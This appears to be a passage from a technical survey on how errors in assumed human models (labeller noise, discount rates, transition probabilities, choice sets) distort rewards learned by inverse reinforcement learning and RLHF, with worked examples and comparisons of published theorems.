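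One remedy is to estimate a separate β for each labeller. The random clickers in the example would get β = 0, so their labels would no longer affect the learned rewards, which would return to 4, 3, 1.5 and 0. This requires a record of who gave each label, and enough labels from each person to estimate their β.

Another approach is to learn the curve. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) fits the scores and the curve together, requiring only that the curve never falls. Kallus also leaves the curve unrestricted, but learns the policy directly. Neither approach can determine the overall scale from comparisons alone, because doubling all the rewards and stretching the curve to match fits the data equally well. A single curve for all prompts also can't correct for noise that differs between prompts.

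### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. This is true of best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N responses and the one the reward model scores highest is used. A wrong β does no harm there, even if it varies by prompt. The argument does not extend to KL-penalised training, where the sizes of the gaps between scores matter, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that it does.

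They also prove that a model which agrees closely with noisy labels will mostly agree with the true order, for any noise curve on which larger gaps make mistakes rarer. But the proof applies only if the model matches more than 85% of the labels. A perfect model matches only the labels that the labellers get right, so the guarantee requires very good labellers. In the paper's example, labellers who pick the better of two responses one standard deviation apart 96% of the time get only 84% of random pairs right.

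That example also shows why an error rate is a poor measure of β. Careful people comparing similar responses can make as many mistakes as careless people comparing very different ones.

Sun and colleagues treated the scores of an existing reward model as the truth and added logistic noise, with β between 0.5 and 10. This made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong, a range they chose to resemble human labelling. They then trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons and tested them by best-of-500 sampling. Bradley–Terry reward models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but above that they did worse than simple classifiers, which predict whether a response won from that response alone. The noise had exactly the shape that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so a misspecified curve cannot explain why it did worse, and limited data is a more likely cause.

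### Preferences close to certainty

The shape of the curve matters most when labellers almost always agree. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how a model's prediction for a pair nobody compared depends on the pairs people did compare. They prove that a tiny change in a near-certain preference can cause a change in the prediction that is larger by any factor. The proof covers every smooth, symmetric, increasing noise curve, including the logistic curve.

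In their example, labellers prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time. Two reward models learn slightly different values for the first preference, 99.99% and 98.01%. The first model then predicts that people prefer A to B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper gives 96% for the first model, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

A little carelessness can cause this kind of shift. If the true preferences are 99.99% and 98%, and 2% of labels are random clicks, the predicted preference for A over B falls from 99.5% to 75%.

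Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The data favoured the first animal over the second 99% of the time and never compared the first with the third. They varied the share favouring the second over the third from 0 to 100%. The trained model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. But the theory did not predict some of the large swings, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and difficulties in training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such swings happen than that the formula explains them.

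## Small, arbitrary errors in the human model

A wrong β is an error of a known kind, but more often developers don't know what form the error takes and can only hope that it is small. Skalse and Abate prove that in IRL, even a human model that predicts every choice to within a percentage point does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small errors are harmless under extra assumptions, and argue that the exceptions are contrived.

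Both results partly carry over to RLHF. A tiny bias can reverse the learned order when labellers are close to indifferent, and small errors are guaranteed to stay small only if the compared pairs differ from one another in enough ways.

### Opposite rewards, almost the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate ask when the learned reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true one in STARC distance, provided the person's behaviour stays within δ of what the human model f predicts, whatever their reward function. (As before, f must be able to fit the data.) Theorem 2 of their conference paper shows that this guarantee holds exactly when any two reward functions more than ε apart produce behaviour more than δ apart under f.

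To see why, suppose R₁ and R₂ are far apart but lead to nearly the same behaviour. A tiny quirk may make a person who wants R₁ behave exactly as f predicts for someone who wants R₂. The learner will then infer R₂.

Theorem 3 of the same paper shows that no continuous human model passes this test, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the predicted behaviour. Both the Boltzmann-rational and the maximal causal entropy models are continuous. Since 1 is the largest possible STARC distance, there is no guarantee for continuous models.

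The proof relies on people with very weak preferences. Suppose one person very slightly prefers a warm room and switches the heater on 50.1% of the time, while another very slightly prefers a cold room and switches it on 49.9% of the time. Their reward functions are opposites, at STARC distance 1, but their behaviour differs by only 0.2 percentage points.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this example is not too concerning by itself, because few people have a reward function so close to zero. But they prove that the problem remains even among reward functions of some fixed length (the square root of the summed squares), because potential shaping can make a reward function longer without changing what the person wants. For a single prompt, shaping just adds the same constant to every answer's reward. Rewards of 10.02 and 10 for two answers have the same length as rewards of 10 and 10.02 and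 are nearly identical to them, but they rank the answers in the opposite order.

### A bound on the damage

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function with a list of parameters θ and measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the learned and true parameters. They measure the error in the human model as the KL divergence between real and predicted behaviour.

Small, arbitrary errors in the human model also have a worst case. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ sets whether they like high or low numbers. The person likes low numbers but greatly overvalues a narrow range around 1. The learner sees one choice, the number 1, and infers that the person likes high numbers. If the range is narrow enough, the person will almost never pick from it, so the human model is almost exactly right, but the learner still gets θ as wrong as it can be.

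Their Theorem 2 extends this to any dataset, any assumed model and any environment with continuous actions. The largest squared error that the argument can guarantee is a quarter of the maximum possible, not over half as the paper states, because an estimate in the middle of a range is never off by more than half the range. Hong and colleagues do not expect this worst case in practice, because the person's quirk has to fall on exactly the actions that the learner recorded.

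Their positive result, also called Theorem 3, is

E‖θ_learned − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(real behaviour ‖ predicted behaviour)]

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires that the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. Hong and colleagues assume this for both the real and the predicted behaviour.

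With unlimited data, a shorter argument needs the curvature assumption only for the predicted behaviour. The learner picks the θ that fits best. The true θ fits worse, but by no more than the error in the human model. If the true θ is a distance d from the best fit, the curvature makes its fit worse by at least c·d²/2, so d² is at most 2/c times the model error. That error is a KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of the error in the probabilities, so halving the error in the probabilities halves the limit on d.

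The assumption can fail in very simple settings. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is the best move only if θ is below 4 or above 6. Seeing someone go up is then evidence for both ranges, and a small error in the model could move the learner's estimate from one to the other.

### Ten people landing a spacecraft

To test whether the bound describes real people, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how people played. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre.

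Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gave the learner human models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model came closer to the imitation policy, and they saw no sign that a small model error could produce a terrible reward. Results were similar with simulated players who were still learning the game.

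This is encouraging, but it's weak evidence about arbitrary errors, because the human models improved along a single path directly toward the true model and the learner had only one number to infer. The study also could not have produced the failure that Skalse and Abate describe, because no player was close to indifferent about where to land.

### What the two sides disagree about

Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions, since two reward functions can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also point out that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that only one does. They call strong log-concavity opaque because nobody has shown that it typically holds.

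Hong and colleagues concede much of this. They measured distance between parameters because a developer may later use the reward in an unknown environment, and some environments would amplify any error, however small. They suggest developing better measures of similarity in future work, and they treat the fact that more than one reward can fit the same data as a separate problem. They also warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity does not hold could end up with a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

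One objection to worst-case results is that a single contrived example can decide the outcome. Skalse and Abate accept that this is true of their definition of robustness. They suggest instead choosing a set of reward functions that probably contains the true one, and proving robustness only for that set.

The two sets of theorems do not contradict each other. Suppose the only parameter is the reward gap between two answers, and its true value is 0.02 but the learned value is −0.02. Hong and colleagues would measure a squared error of only 0.0016, while the STARC distance is 1. Which measure is more useful depends on how the reward is used. Under a KL penalty with λ = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the reversal only lowers the policy's chance of giving the better answer from 51% to 49%. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so the worse answer beats the better one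 every time.

### Labellers who are nearly indifferent

Skalse and Abate prove their two theorems only for policies, but the arguments require only a way to measure how different two sets of data are and a continuous human model. The Bradley–Terry model is continuous, so the same conclusion follows for comparisons. Limiting the error in labellers' preferences, however strictly, does not guarantee that the learned reward will be at a STARC distance below 1 from the true reward.

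For example, suppose the true reward for answer A is 0.02 higher than for answer B. By the Bradley–Terry formula, labellers should prefer A 50.5% of the time. If a slight liking for B's formatting makes them choose A only 49.5% of the time, the learned gap is −0.02 and the order is reversed. Even without this bias, a developer would need about 38,000 judgements of this one pair to distinguish 50.5% from 50% with 95% confidence.

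Assuming a minimum gap between answers would rule this out. If A is better than B by at least 0.5, an unbiased labeller picks A at least 62% of the time, so a bias of up to 12 percentage points can't reverse the order. With a minimum gap of 0.1, a bias of more than 2.5 points could reverse it.

To protect the policy order as well, the gaps need a maximum, because the order depends on their sizes and a preference close to certainty gives little information about how large a gap is. With both limits, a small enough error in the preferences always means a small STARC distance. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, because the limits apply to the gaps, which shaping cannot inflate, rather than to the length of the reward function.

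The minimum does not have to hold for every pair. If three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0.98, and a small bias swaps the last two, the STARC distance is only 0.02. The distance becomes large only when labellers barely prefer any answer to any other.

The problem can do harm, even though mixing up two equally good answers does not, because comparisons show the gap between answers only relative to the labellers' noise. A preference of 50.5% may mean that two answers are almost equally good, or that one is much better and labellers can hardly tell. With β = 0.02, a true gap of 1 also produces a preference of 50.5%. A subtle flaw in a contract could easily be this hard to see, and a bias of one percentage point would then reverse a preference that matters a great deal. Assuming a minimum gap therefore means assuming that labellers can see every important difference.

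The worst case from Hong and colleagues is harder to reproduce with comparisons. It depends on a person overvaluing a very small part of a continuous range, but a label has only two possible values. If the KL divergence is small for every pair, every preference probability must be nearly right. The worst case can be reproduced only if the divergence has to be small on average rather than for every pair. Labellers could then be badly wrong about just the pairs in the dataset, which are a negligible share of all possible pairs.

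### Whether the pairs differ in enough ways

The positive result needs curvature, and comparisons supply it only in part. Suppose the reward is linear, so that r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of known features such as accuracy and length. The log-likelihood of one label is then log σ(θ · z), where z is the difference between the features of the winner and those of the loser. This function is concave. In the direction of a unit vector u, it curves downwards at the rate

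p · (1 − p) · (u · z)²

where p is the predicted preference. In any direction at right angles to z, the curvature is zero. If two answers differ only in length, the label reveals nothing about how much people value accuracy.

Strong log-concavity must hold for each observation separately, and it therefore fails when the reward has two or more parameters. But the argument above used only the curvature of the average fit, so the bound still holds for comparisons if c is the smallest average curvature in any direction. This c is positive only if the differences z together span the parameter space.

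Even then, c can be so small that the bound is nearly useless. Suppose people's true weights are 1 on accuracy and 0 on length. In every pair, one answer is 1 unit more accurate than the other. In half of the pairs, the more accurate answer is also 1 unit longer. In the other half, the difference in length depends on which of two scenarios we consider. Unbiased labellers would prefer the more accurate answer 73.1% of the time in every pair, but suppose a small bias lowers this to 72.1% in the second half of the pairs.

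| Length of the more accurate answer in the second half | Learned weight on accuracy | Learned weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit shorter | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 units longer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The one-point bias does almost no damage when accurate answers are sometimes shorter, but when they are always longer, it leads the learner to give length as much weight as accuracy. Real data is probably closer to the second case, since more thorough answers tend to be longer.

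Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study coverage with limited data. They assume a linear reward and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With d features and n comparisons, the error in the estimated reward weights θ shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). They weight the error in each direction by how much the compared pairs vary in that direction, so a large error in a direction that the pairs hardly cover adds little to the total.

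To guarantee a good policy, Zhu and colleagues need the pairs to cover the direction from a reference point, such as the features of a typical answer, to the average features of the best policy's answers. In the simplest case, with one prompt and a separate score for each answer, the pairs meet this requirement if chains of comparisons connect all the answers.

Even when the data cover the best policy, a learner that simply maximises the fitted reward can do badly. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which this learner loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons it has. A pessimistic learner judges each policy by the lowest value compatible with the data, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues think the KL penalty serves a similar purpose, because it keeps the policy close to answers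 that the data cover.

Pessimism protects against having too little data but not against biased labels, because as the data grow, the range of rewards compatible with them narrows around the wrong one.

### Newer bounds

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 bound the effect of particular errors. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), the labels still follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the learner cannot see part of the situation, such as a user's goals during a conversation. It has to estimate the hidden part with an imperfect model, so it computes slightly wrong features for each transcript.

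Their limit on the reward error has one part that shrinks as labellers make more comparisons and another that extra comparisons don't directly reduce. The second part grows with the square root of the error in the estimates, so reducing it by a factor of 10 takes estimates that are 100 times as accurate. The limit also has a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward gap between two transcripts, and is about 22,000 for a gap of 10. Small errors in the estimates do lead to small errors in the reward, but the guarantee may be too loose to be useful in practice.

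*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* looks at the trained policy instead of the reward. In this 2025 paper, a labeller overrates one response by δ because of a mistaken belief, and the policy chooses responses with the same noise as the labeller. The odds of that response then rise by a factor of e^(βδ), where a higher β means less noise. If δ is 0.1, a response that should appear half the time appears 52% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 20, so in this setting small mistakes affect the policy less when labellers are noisier. The paper presents its bound as a guide to intuition, not as a tight estimate.

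*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a more dramatic claim, about preferences that no reward function fits. If the Bradley–Terry model is exact, ranking n answers takes on the order of n log n comparisons. According to the paper, any misspecification raises this to the order of n²/η², where η is the largest error in any preference probability.

The n² is plausible, because comparing A with B and B with C no longer determines how A compares with C, so labellers may have to compare every pair directly. The η² is less plausible, because it implies that the number of comparisons grows without limit as the error shrinks, then suddenly drops when the error reaches zero.

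### Neural reward models

The guarantees for linear rewards do not extend to the neural networks that developers use as reward models. Zhu and colleagues treat the features as fixed, but acknowledge that the developers of InstructGPT also trained the layers that compute them. Once the features can change, the log-likelihood is no longer concave in the parameters. Different parameters can also produce identical rewards. For example, swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the score of any answer. So there is no single true θ, and the distance between two sets of parameters is a poor measure of how much their rewards differ.

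The log-likelihood is still concave in the reward gaps themselves, which allows a weaker guarantee. If a network is flexible enough to match every preference, each learned gap equals the log-odds of that preference. For gaps of up to 1, a one-percentage-point error in a preference then changes the gap by only about 0.05, regardless of the other pairs. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for limited data. For a general class of reward functions, the average squared error in the gaps shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. But the bound assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and it applies only to pairs that labellers compared.

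RLHF then trains the policy to produce high-scoring answers, which may be quite different from the answers in the data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes weighting some comparisons more heavily to correct for this shift, and includes an error bound for the method. Reweighting can help when answers like the policy's new ones are rare in the data, but not when they are missing.

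## The wrong discount rate or the wrong picture of the environment

Besides β, the standard IRL models need a discount rate γ and a transition function, and both are hard to know. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, and that the rate someone used is often hard to work out afterwards.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that if the learner's discount rate or transition function is even slightly wrong, the learned reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one (Theorem 3.7). They presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would still give a nearly correct reward, but left the question for later. In their 2024 conference paper, they proved that however close the assumed discount rate is to the real one, the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5 (Theorem 4). The same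 is true of the transition function (Theorem 5).

To see how bad this is, consider a learner that ignores the data and rates all policies as equally good. Its reward function is exactly 0.5 away from the reward function of anyone who has preferences at all. A learner with a slightly wrong discount rate therefore has no better guarantee than one that learns nothing. (The paper describes 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated reward functions, but by its own formula that distance is about 0.71.)

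### Why a tiny error in the discount rate is enough

The paper's appendix explains Theorem 4 with a three-state example. A person can go from the first state to the last either directly or through a middle state. A loan has this structure, because the person can borrow now and repay one step later, or not borrow.

Suppose borrowing brings a reward of 90 and repaying one step later costs 100. To a person with γ = 0.9, the loan is worth 90 − 0.9 · 100 = 0. Lending on the same terms, which costs 90 now and returns 100 later, is also worth 0. Adding either pair of payments to a reward function leaves this person's behaviour unchanged, so no observer can tell which pair, if any, is part of the true reward. With γ = 0.91, however, the loan is worth 90 − 91 = −1 and lending is worth +1.

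These payments are an example of potential shaping, with Φ = 100 in the middle state and 0 elsewhere. In general, suppose we add shaping terms built for a discount rate γ and then evaluate a policy at another rate γ′. Apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, the policy's value changes by

(γ − γ′) · E[ Φ(s₁) + γ′ · Φ(s₂) + γ′² · Φ(s₃) + … ]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the policy visits after the start. If the two rates differ by only 0.001, a Φ of 1,000 does as much damage as a Φ of 100 did in the loan. Since the theorem allows any reward function, Φ can always be large enough to outweigh everything else the person cares about.

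The proof compares three discount rates: the one the learner assumes, the one the person actually uses, and the one at which we judge the result. Since the first two differ, at least one of them differs from the third. If the learner's rate differs from the third, the learner could not choose between two reward functions that are opposites at the third rate, even with a correct human model. If the person's rate differs from the third, two people with opposite reward functions can behave identically. The learner gives the same answer for both, and because opposites are at distance 1, that answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

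This argument applies to any human model that is invariant to potential shaping, including the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about short delays.

The danger lies mostly in inferring a reward at one discount rate and using it at another. The theorem evaluates both reward functions at a single rate, so it does not cover the option of planning at the rate the learner assumed. Suppose the learner assumes a rate of 0.91, knows that repaying costs 100, and sees that the person is indifferent to the loan. It infers that borrowing is worth 91. An agent that uses this reward with γ = 0.91 is also indifferent, which is correct, but one that uses it with the person's real rate of 0.9 always borrows. More generally, a Boltzmann-rational person's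 behaviour shows how much worse each action is than the best one, whatever rate the learner assumes. If the agent plans at the assumed rate in the same environment, it finds the person's optimal policy. The ranking of other policies can still change, but only because later mistakes get a slightly different weight.

### The same problem with transition probabilities

Theorem 5 relies on redistribution over next states instead of shaping. Suppose the heater that lights half the time gives a reward of 100 when it lights and −100 when it doesn't. Trying to light it is worth 0. If it actually lights 51% of the time, trying is worth 2, or −2 if the two rewards are swapped. A person who believes it lights 50% of the time behaves the same with either reward.

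Skalse and Abate also give an example on a grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery floor, someone who tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. The following two reward functions have the property they describe.

| Direction in which the person moves | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
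| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, both reward functions give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so they lead to identical behaviour. On a dry floor, where only straight moves happen, they are exact opposites.

A difference between the assumed and real transition functions for one action in one state is enough to undermine robustness. Either the learner or the person can be mistaken about the environment. A learner may know the environment perfectly and still be wrong about what the person expects to happen.

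Forbidding rewards that depend on the next state rules out redistribution, but the transition probabilities still affect which reward functions fit the behaviour. The 2023 paper shows that shaping then uses γ · E[Φ(next state)] in place of γΦ(next state), and this average depends on the transition probabilities.

The workaround is less useful for transitions. A developer can choose an agent's discount rate, but the real environment determines what the agent's actions lead to.

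### Why experiments find only gradual errors

Hong and colleagues studied the same two mistakes and reached a far more optimistic conclusion. Their Corollary 5 concerns a learner that assumes a discount rate γ₁ when the person's real rate is γ₂, with both following the entropy model:

average KL(real behaviour ‖ predicted behaviour) ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

Here |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. Corollary 4 gives the equivalent bound for transitions, replacing |γ₁ − γ₂| with the largest total difference between the real and assumed transition probabilities for any action, and the denominator with (1 − γ)². Under strong log-concavity, Theorem 3 converts both into bounds on the squared error in the reward parameters, which shrink to zero as the bias does.

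The limits are very loose when people care about the distant future. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, an assumed discount rate of 0.98 and a real rate of 0.97, the right-hand side is 500. It would fall below 1 only if the two rates agreed to within about 0.00001.

In simulations by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, the learner's error grew gradually with the simulated person's bias. They used three grids of 8 × 4 squares, each with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava worth nothing. Anyone who reached the waypoint or the lava had to stay there, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal when the waypoint was the safer choice. Others discounted too heavily and settled for the waypoint. The learner assumed neither bias and had to infer which of 64 values between 1 and 4 the goal had.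 Its error grew gradually on all three grids, and simulated Lunar Lander players who misjudged the strength of their engines produced similar results.

A simpler version of the grid shows why. Suppose nobody slips, the waypoint is 2 steps away and the goal is 10. Someone with γ = 0.97 is indifferent between them if the goal is worth 0.97⁻⁸, or 1.28, times as much as the waypoint. A learner that assumes γ = 0.98 infers from this indifference a ratio of 1.18. The error is limited because the learner can adjust only one number, the goal's value relative to the waypoint. Adjusting it can't produce the loan's pattern of a large reward on one step and a nearly equal penalty on the next.

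Both sets of results can be true because they rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including those with huge rewards that almost cancel. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits best, which rules out the problem. The damage in Theorem 4 comes entirely from the part of the reward that behaviour leaves undetermined, so it cannot appear in an experiment that fixes this part in advance.

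Skalse and Abate mention one restriction that would protect the learner from a wrong discount rate. If only one transition carries any reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But this helps only if the person's rewards really have that form. Borrowing, studying for a degree and exercising all exchange something now for something of similar size later, so gains and losses that nearly cancel are less unusual than the algebra makes them look.

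### Single answers have no future to discount

Neither theorem carries over to ordinary RLHF, where each episode is a single response with nothing after it to discount. Theorem 4 excludes environments where actions don't influence the next state.

Transition probabilities are irrelevant for another reason. Labellers compare text that the model has written, and the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the rewards of the two responses, so it has no next-state probability that could be wrong.

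A discount rate can still cause trouble during policy training if the developer treats each token as a step. Suppose answer A has 100 tokens and a score of 1, answer B has 1,000 tokens and a score of 2, and the policy receives the score at the final token with γ = 0.999. Comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, so adding 10 to both scores or subtracting 10 from both would fit the comparisons equally well.

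| Constant added to both scores | A after discounting | B after discounting | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.95 | 4.41 | A |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 | A |
| −10 | −8.14 | −2.94 | B |

With γ = 1, which Lambert describes as the usual setting, B wins in every row. With γ = 0.999, the winner depends on an arbitrary constant, by the same mechanism as in Theorem 4. The comparisons don't determine this constant, which is harmless when γ = 1 but harmful when γ = 0.999.

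### Comparing clips and whole episodes

Labellers can also compare behaviour that takes many steps, such as a robot's movements or a long conversation. The two theorems don't cover this case, so the answers below are deductions from the invariance results that Skalse and colleagues proved for comparisons.

If labellers can compare any two fragments, noisy comparisons leave no ambiguity from potential shaping, and the premise of Theorem 4 fails. A wrong discount rate then shows up as a poor fit. Suppose two consecutive steps have rewards of 1 and 2, and labellers discount at 0.9. Comparing each step with an empty fragment reveals its reward, because the first step of a fragment is never discounted. The two steps together are worth 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8, so labellers prefer the pair to an empty fragment 94% of the time. A learner that assumes γ = 0.5 predicts 88%. The learner is still not robust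 by the formal definition, because it violates the image condition, but the developer can see the problem and calculate the correct rate from the data.

Noisy comparisons of whole episodes are more troublesome, because they leave shaping undetermined if Φ is the same in every starting state. The loan meets this condition, since Φ is 0 at the start and 100 only after borrowing. Labellers who discount at 0.9 are indifferent between an episode with the loan and one without it, and they would be equally indifferent if the payments were reversed. A learner that splits the reward into steps therefore cannot rule out either version, but an agent trained with γ = 0.91 would favour the loan under one and avoid it under the other. So the discount theorem carries over to whole episodes, provided that the policy can influence which states it visits after the start.

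The transition theorem does not carry over to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because comparisons of episodes reveal the value of each outcome separately, so redistributing reward between outcomes would change the data.

Whether full-episode comparisons reveal a wrong discount rate depends on whether states can recur. The room may return to 68°F many times, and if γ is wrong, a single reward for that temperature usually can't match the labels at all those times. In a conversation, the state includes everything said so far, so it never recurs. If labellers discount at 0.9 per turn and the learner assumes γ = 1, the learner can still match every label by scaling down the reward by a further factor of 0.9 with each successive turn.

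These shrunken rewards do no harm if the agent also uses γ = 1, because they add up to the total the labellers had in mind. But if the developer trains the agent with γ = 0.9, the discount applies twice, and the tenth turn has a weight of 0.15 instead of 0.39.

### Long conversations and agents

The easiest way to avoid splitting the reward is to give each transcript a single score and train with γ = 1. The score then reflects the weight labellers give to early and late steps, which may not be the weighting the developer intends.

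Suppose every step should count equally, but labellers give each step 1% less weight than the one before.

| Steps in the episode | Share of the intended weight that is missing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 80% |

This error grows gradually with the labellers' bias, much as in Hong and colleagues' simulations, but it also grows with the length of the episode. The same mild impatience that hardly matters in a short chat would make labellers almost ignore the second half of a 500-step programming task. People may also make the opposite error and judge an episode mainly by how it ended.

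Transition probabilities matter again when an agent uses tools and the reward model isn't given what the tools returned. Suppose a useful search result is worth 2 and a useless one −1, and the reward model scores the decision to search without the result. If half the searches in the training data succeeded, it learns that searching is worth roughly 0.5. If the search engine then gets worse and only a fifth of searches succeed, searching is worth −0.4, but the reward model still gives it 0.5. A reward model that is given the results can score useful and useless ones separately, so its scores don't have to depend on how often each occurs.

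Transition probabilities also matter if labellers judge a decision by what was likely to happen rather than what did happen, or if part of the situation is hidden from the learner. Zolnouri and Cayci analyse the second case, and their bound implies that the sudden failure in Theorem 5 does not occur even then, at least for the linear rewards they study.

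## What people compare, and with which alternatives in mind

The results so far assume that the learner correctly models which options a person chose between and what the person was judging. If an IRL algorithm wrongly assumes that someone considered an option, it may infer the opposite of what they want. RLHF largely avoids this mistake by showing labellers both answers. A mistake about what labellers are judging makes no difference for single answers, but it can matter in conversations and other long tasks.

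### Options a person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they don't notice any others. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. By Skalse and Abate's Lemma 2.2, this error is harmful because the shopper behaves like someone who saw both packets and thinks the cheaper one is nearly worthless, and that person's reward function ranks policies differently from the shopper's.

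If a person picks an option that isn't on the robot's assumed list, the robot can tell that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied only cases where the chosen option was on both the person's real list and the robot's assumed one. They distinguished five classes of error and tested each in four 20 × 20 gridworlds, with lava to avoid and a goal worth 2. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on their list, and the robot inferred how much they cared about lava and about time. For each class, the researchers used six random pairs of lists per gridworld.

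| Could the person choose the best option? | Error in the robot's list | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The losses are relative to a robot with the correct list of the person's options, so a negative number means the wrong list helped. A wrong list can help because a single demonstration leaves the reward uncertain even for a robot with the correct list. The losses in the first two rows differ only in sign because swapping the two lists turns one error into the other and reverses its effect.

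The median loss was 0 in every class, so the large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses. The largest loss in a single trial was 24.7, about half of the total for its class. Such losses happen when a person has only bad options and picks the least bad. In one example, both of the person's routes are long and cross lava. The robot's list contains the chosen route and several shorter, safer ones, so the robot concludes that the person wants to spend as long as possible in lava.

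Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume the person chose from a long list of options, because the disaster can happen only if the robot's list leaves out something the person could have done. But a long list can still do harm. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". The robot assumed they had also rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and it lost 0.67 as a result. The other experiments used random lists, so they don't show how often real people's blind spots cause each kind of error.

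### Both answers on the screen

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback with a single formula:

P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set C. The grounding function ψ translates each option into behaviour that can be assigned a reward. For example, someone watching a robot can press "off" or do nothing. ψ translates "off" into the robot stopping where it is, and "do nothing" into the robot doing whatever it was about to do. If an option could lead to several outcomes, the formula uses their average reward.

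For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have shown, and the observer has to guess what those were. Jeon and colleagues point out that demonstrations let people choose from far more options than anyone could display, but the observer may guess those options wrong.

In a comparison, C contains only the two answers on the screen, so nobody has to guess the options. The function ψ leaves both answers as they are, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. If both answers are terrible, the learner infers only that the winner is less terrible than the loser. The labels are not evidence for or against better answers that nobody showed.

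### Edits, regenerated answers and abandoned chats

Chatbot developers can also learn from what users do without being asked, but then they again have to guess which options the users were choosing from. Jeon and colleagues write about robots, so the applications to chatbots here are deduced from their formula.

Suppose an answer contains a factual error and a lot of padding. Fixing the error is worth 2 to the user, and fixing the error and cutting the padding is worth 3. The user fixes the error and never thinks about the padding. Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to interpret this kind of feedback. The learner can treat it as a comparison between the original and edited answers, and correctly infer that the edited one is better. Or it can treat the edit as a choice from all possible edits. It then assumes the user considered cutting the padding and decided against it, and infers that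 the user likes padding.

The narrower interpretation is safer, but it can still lead to wrong inferences when users don't edit an answer. If fixing a mistake is worth 0.5 to users and takes effort worth 1, most won't fix it, and a learner that ignores the effort will infer that the mistake makes the answer better.

A user who clicks "regenerate" chooses an unknown new answer over the current one. Suppose the current answer is worth 2, the user hopes for a 3, and the new answer turns out to be worth 1. A developer who records the new answer as preferred to the old one gets the order backwards, because the click shows only that the user expected something better. The developer gets an ordinary comparison only if the user then sees both answers and picks one.

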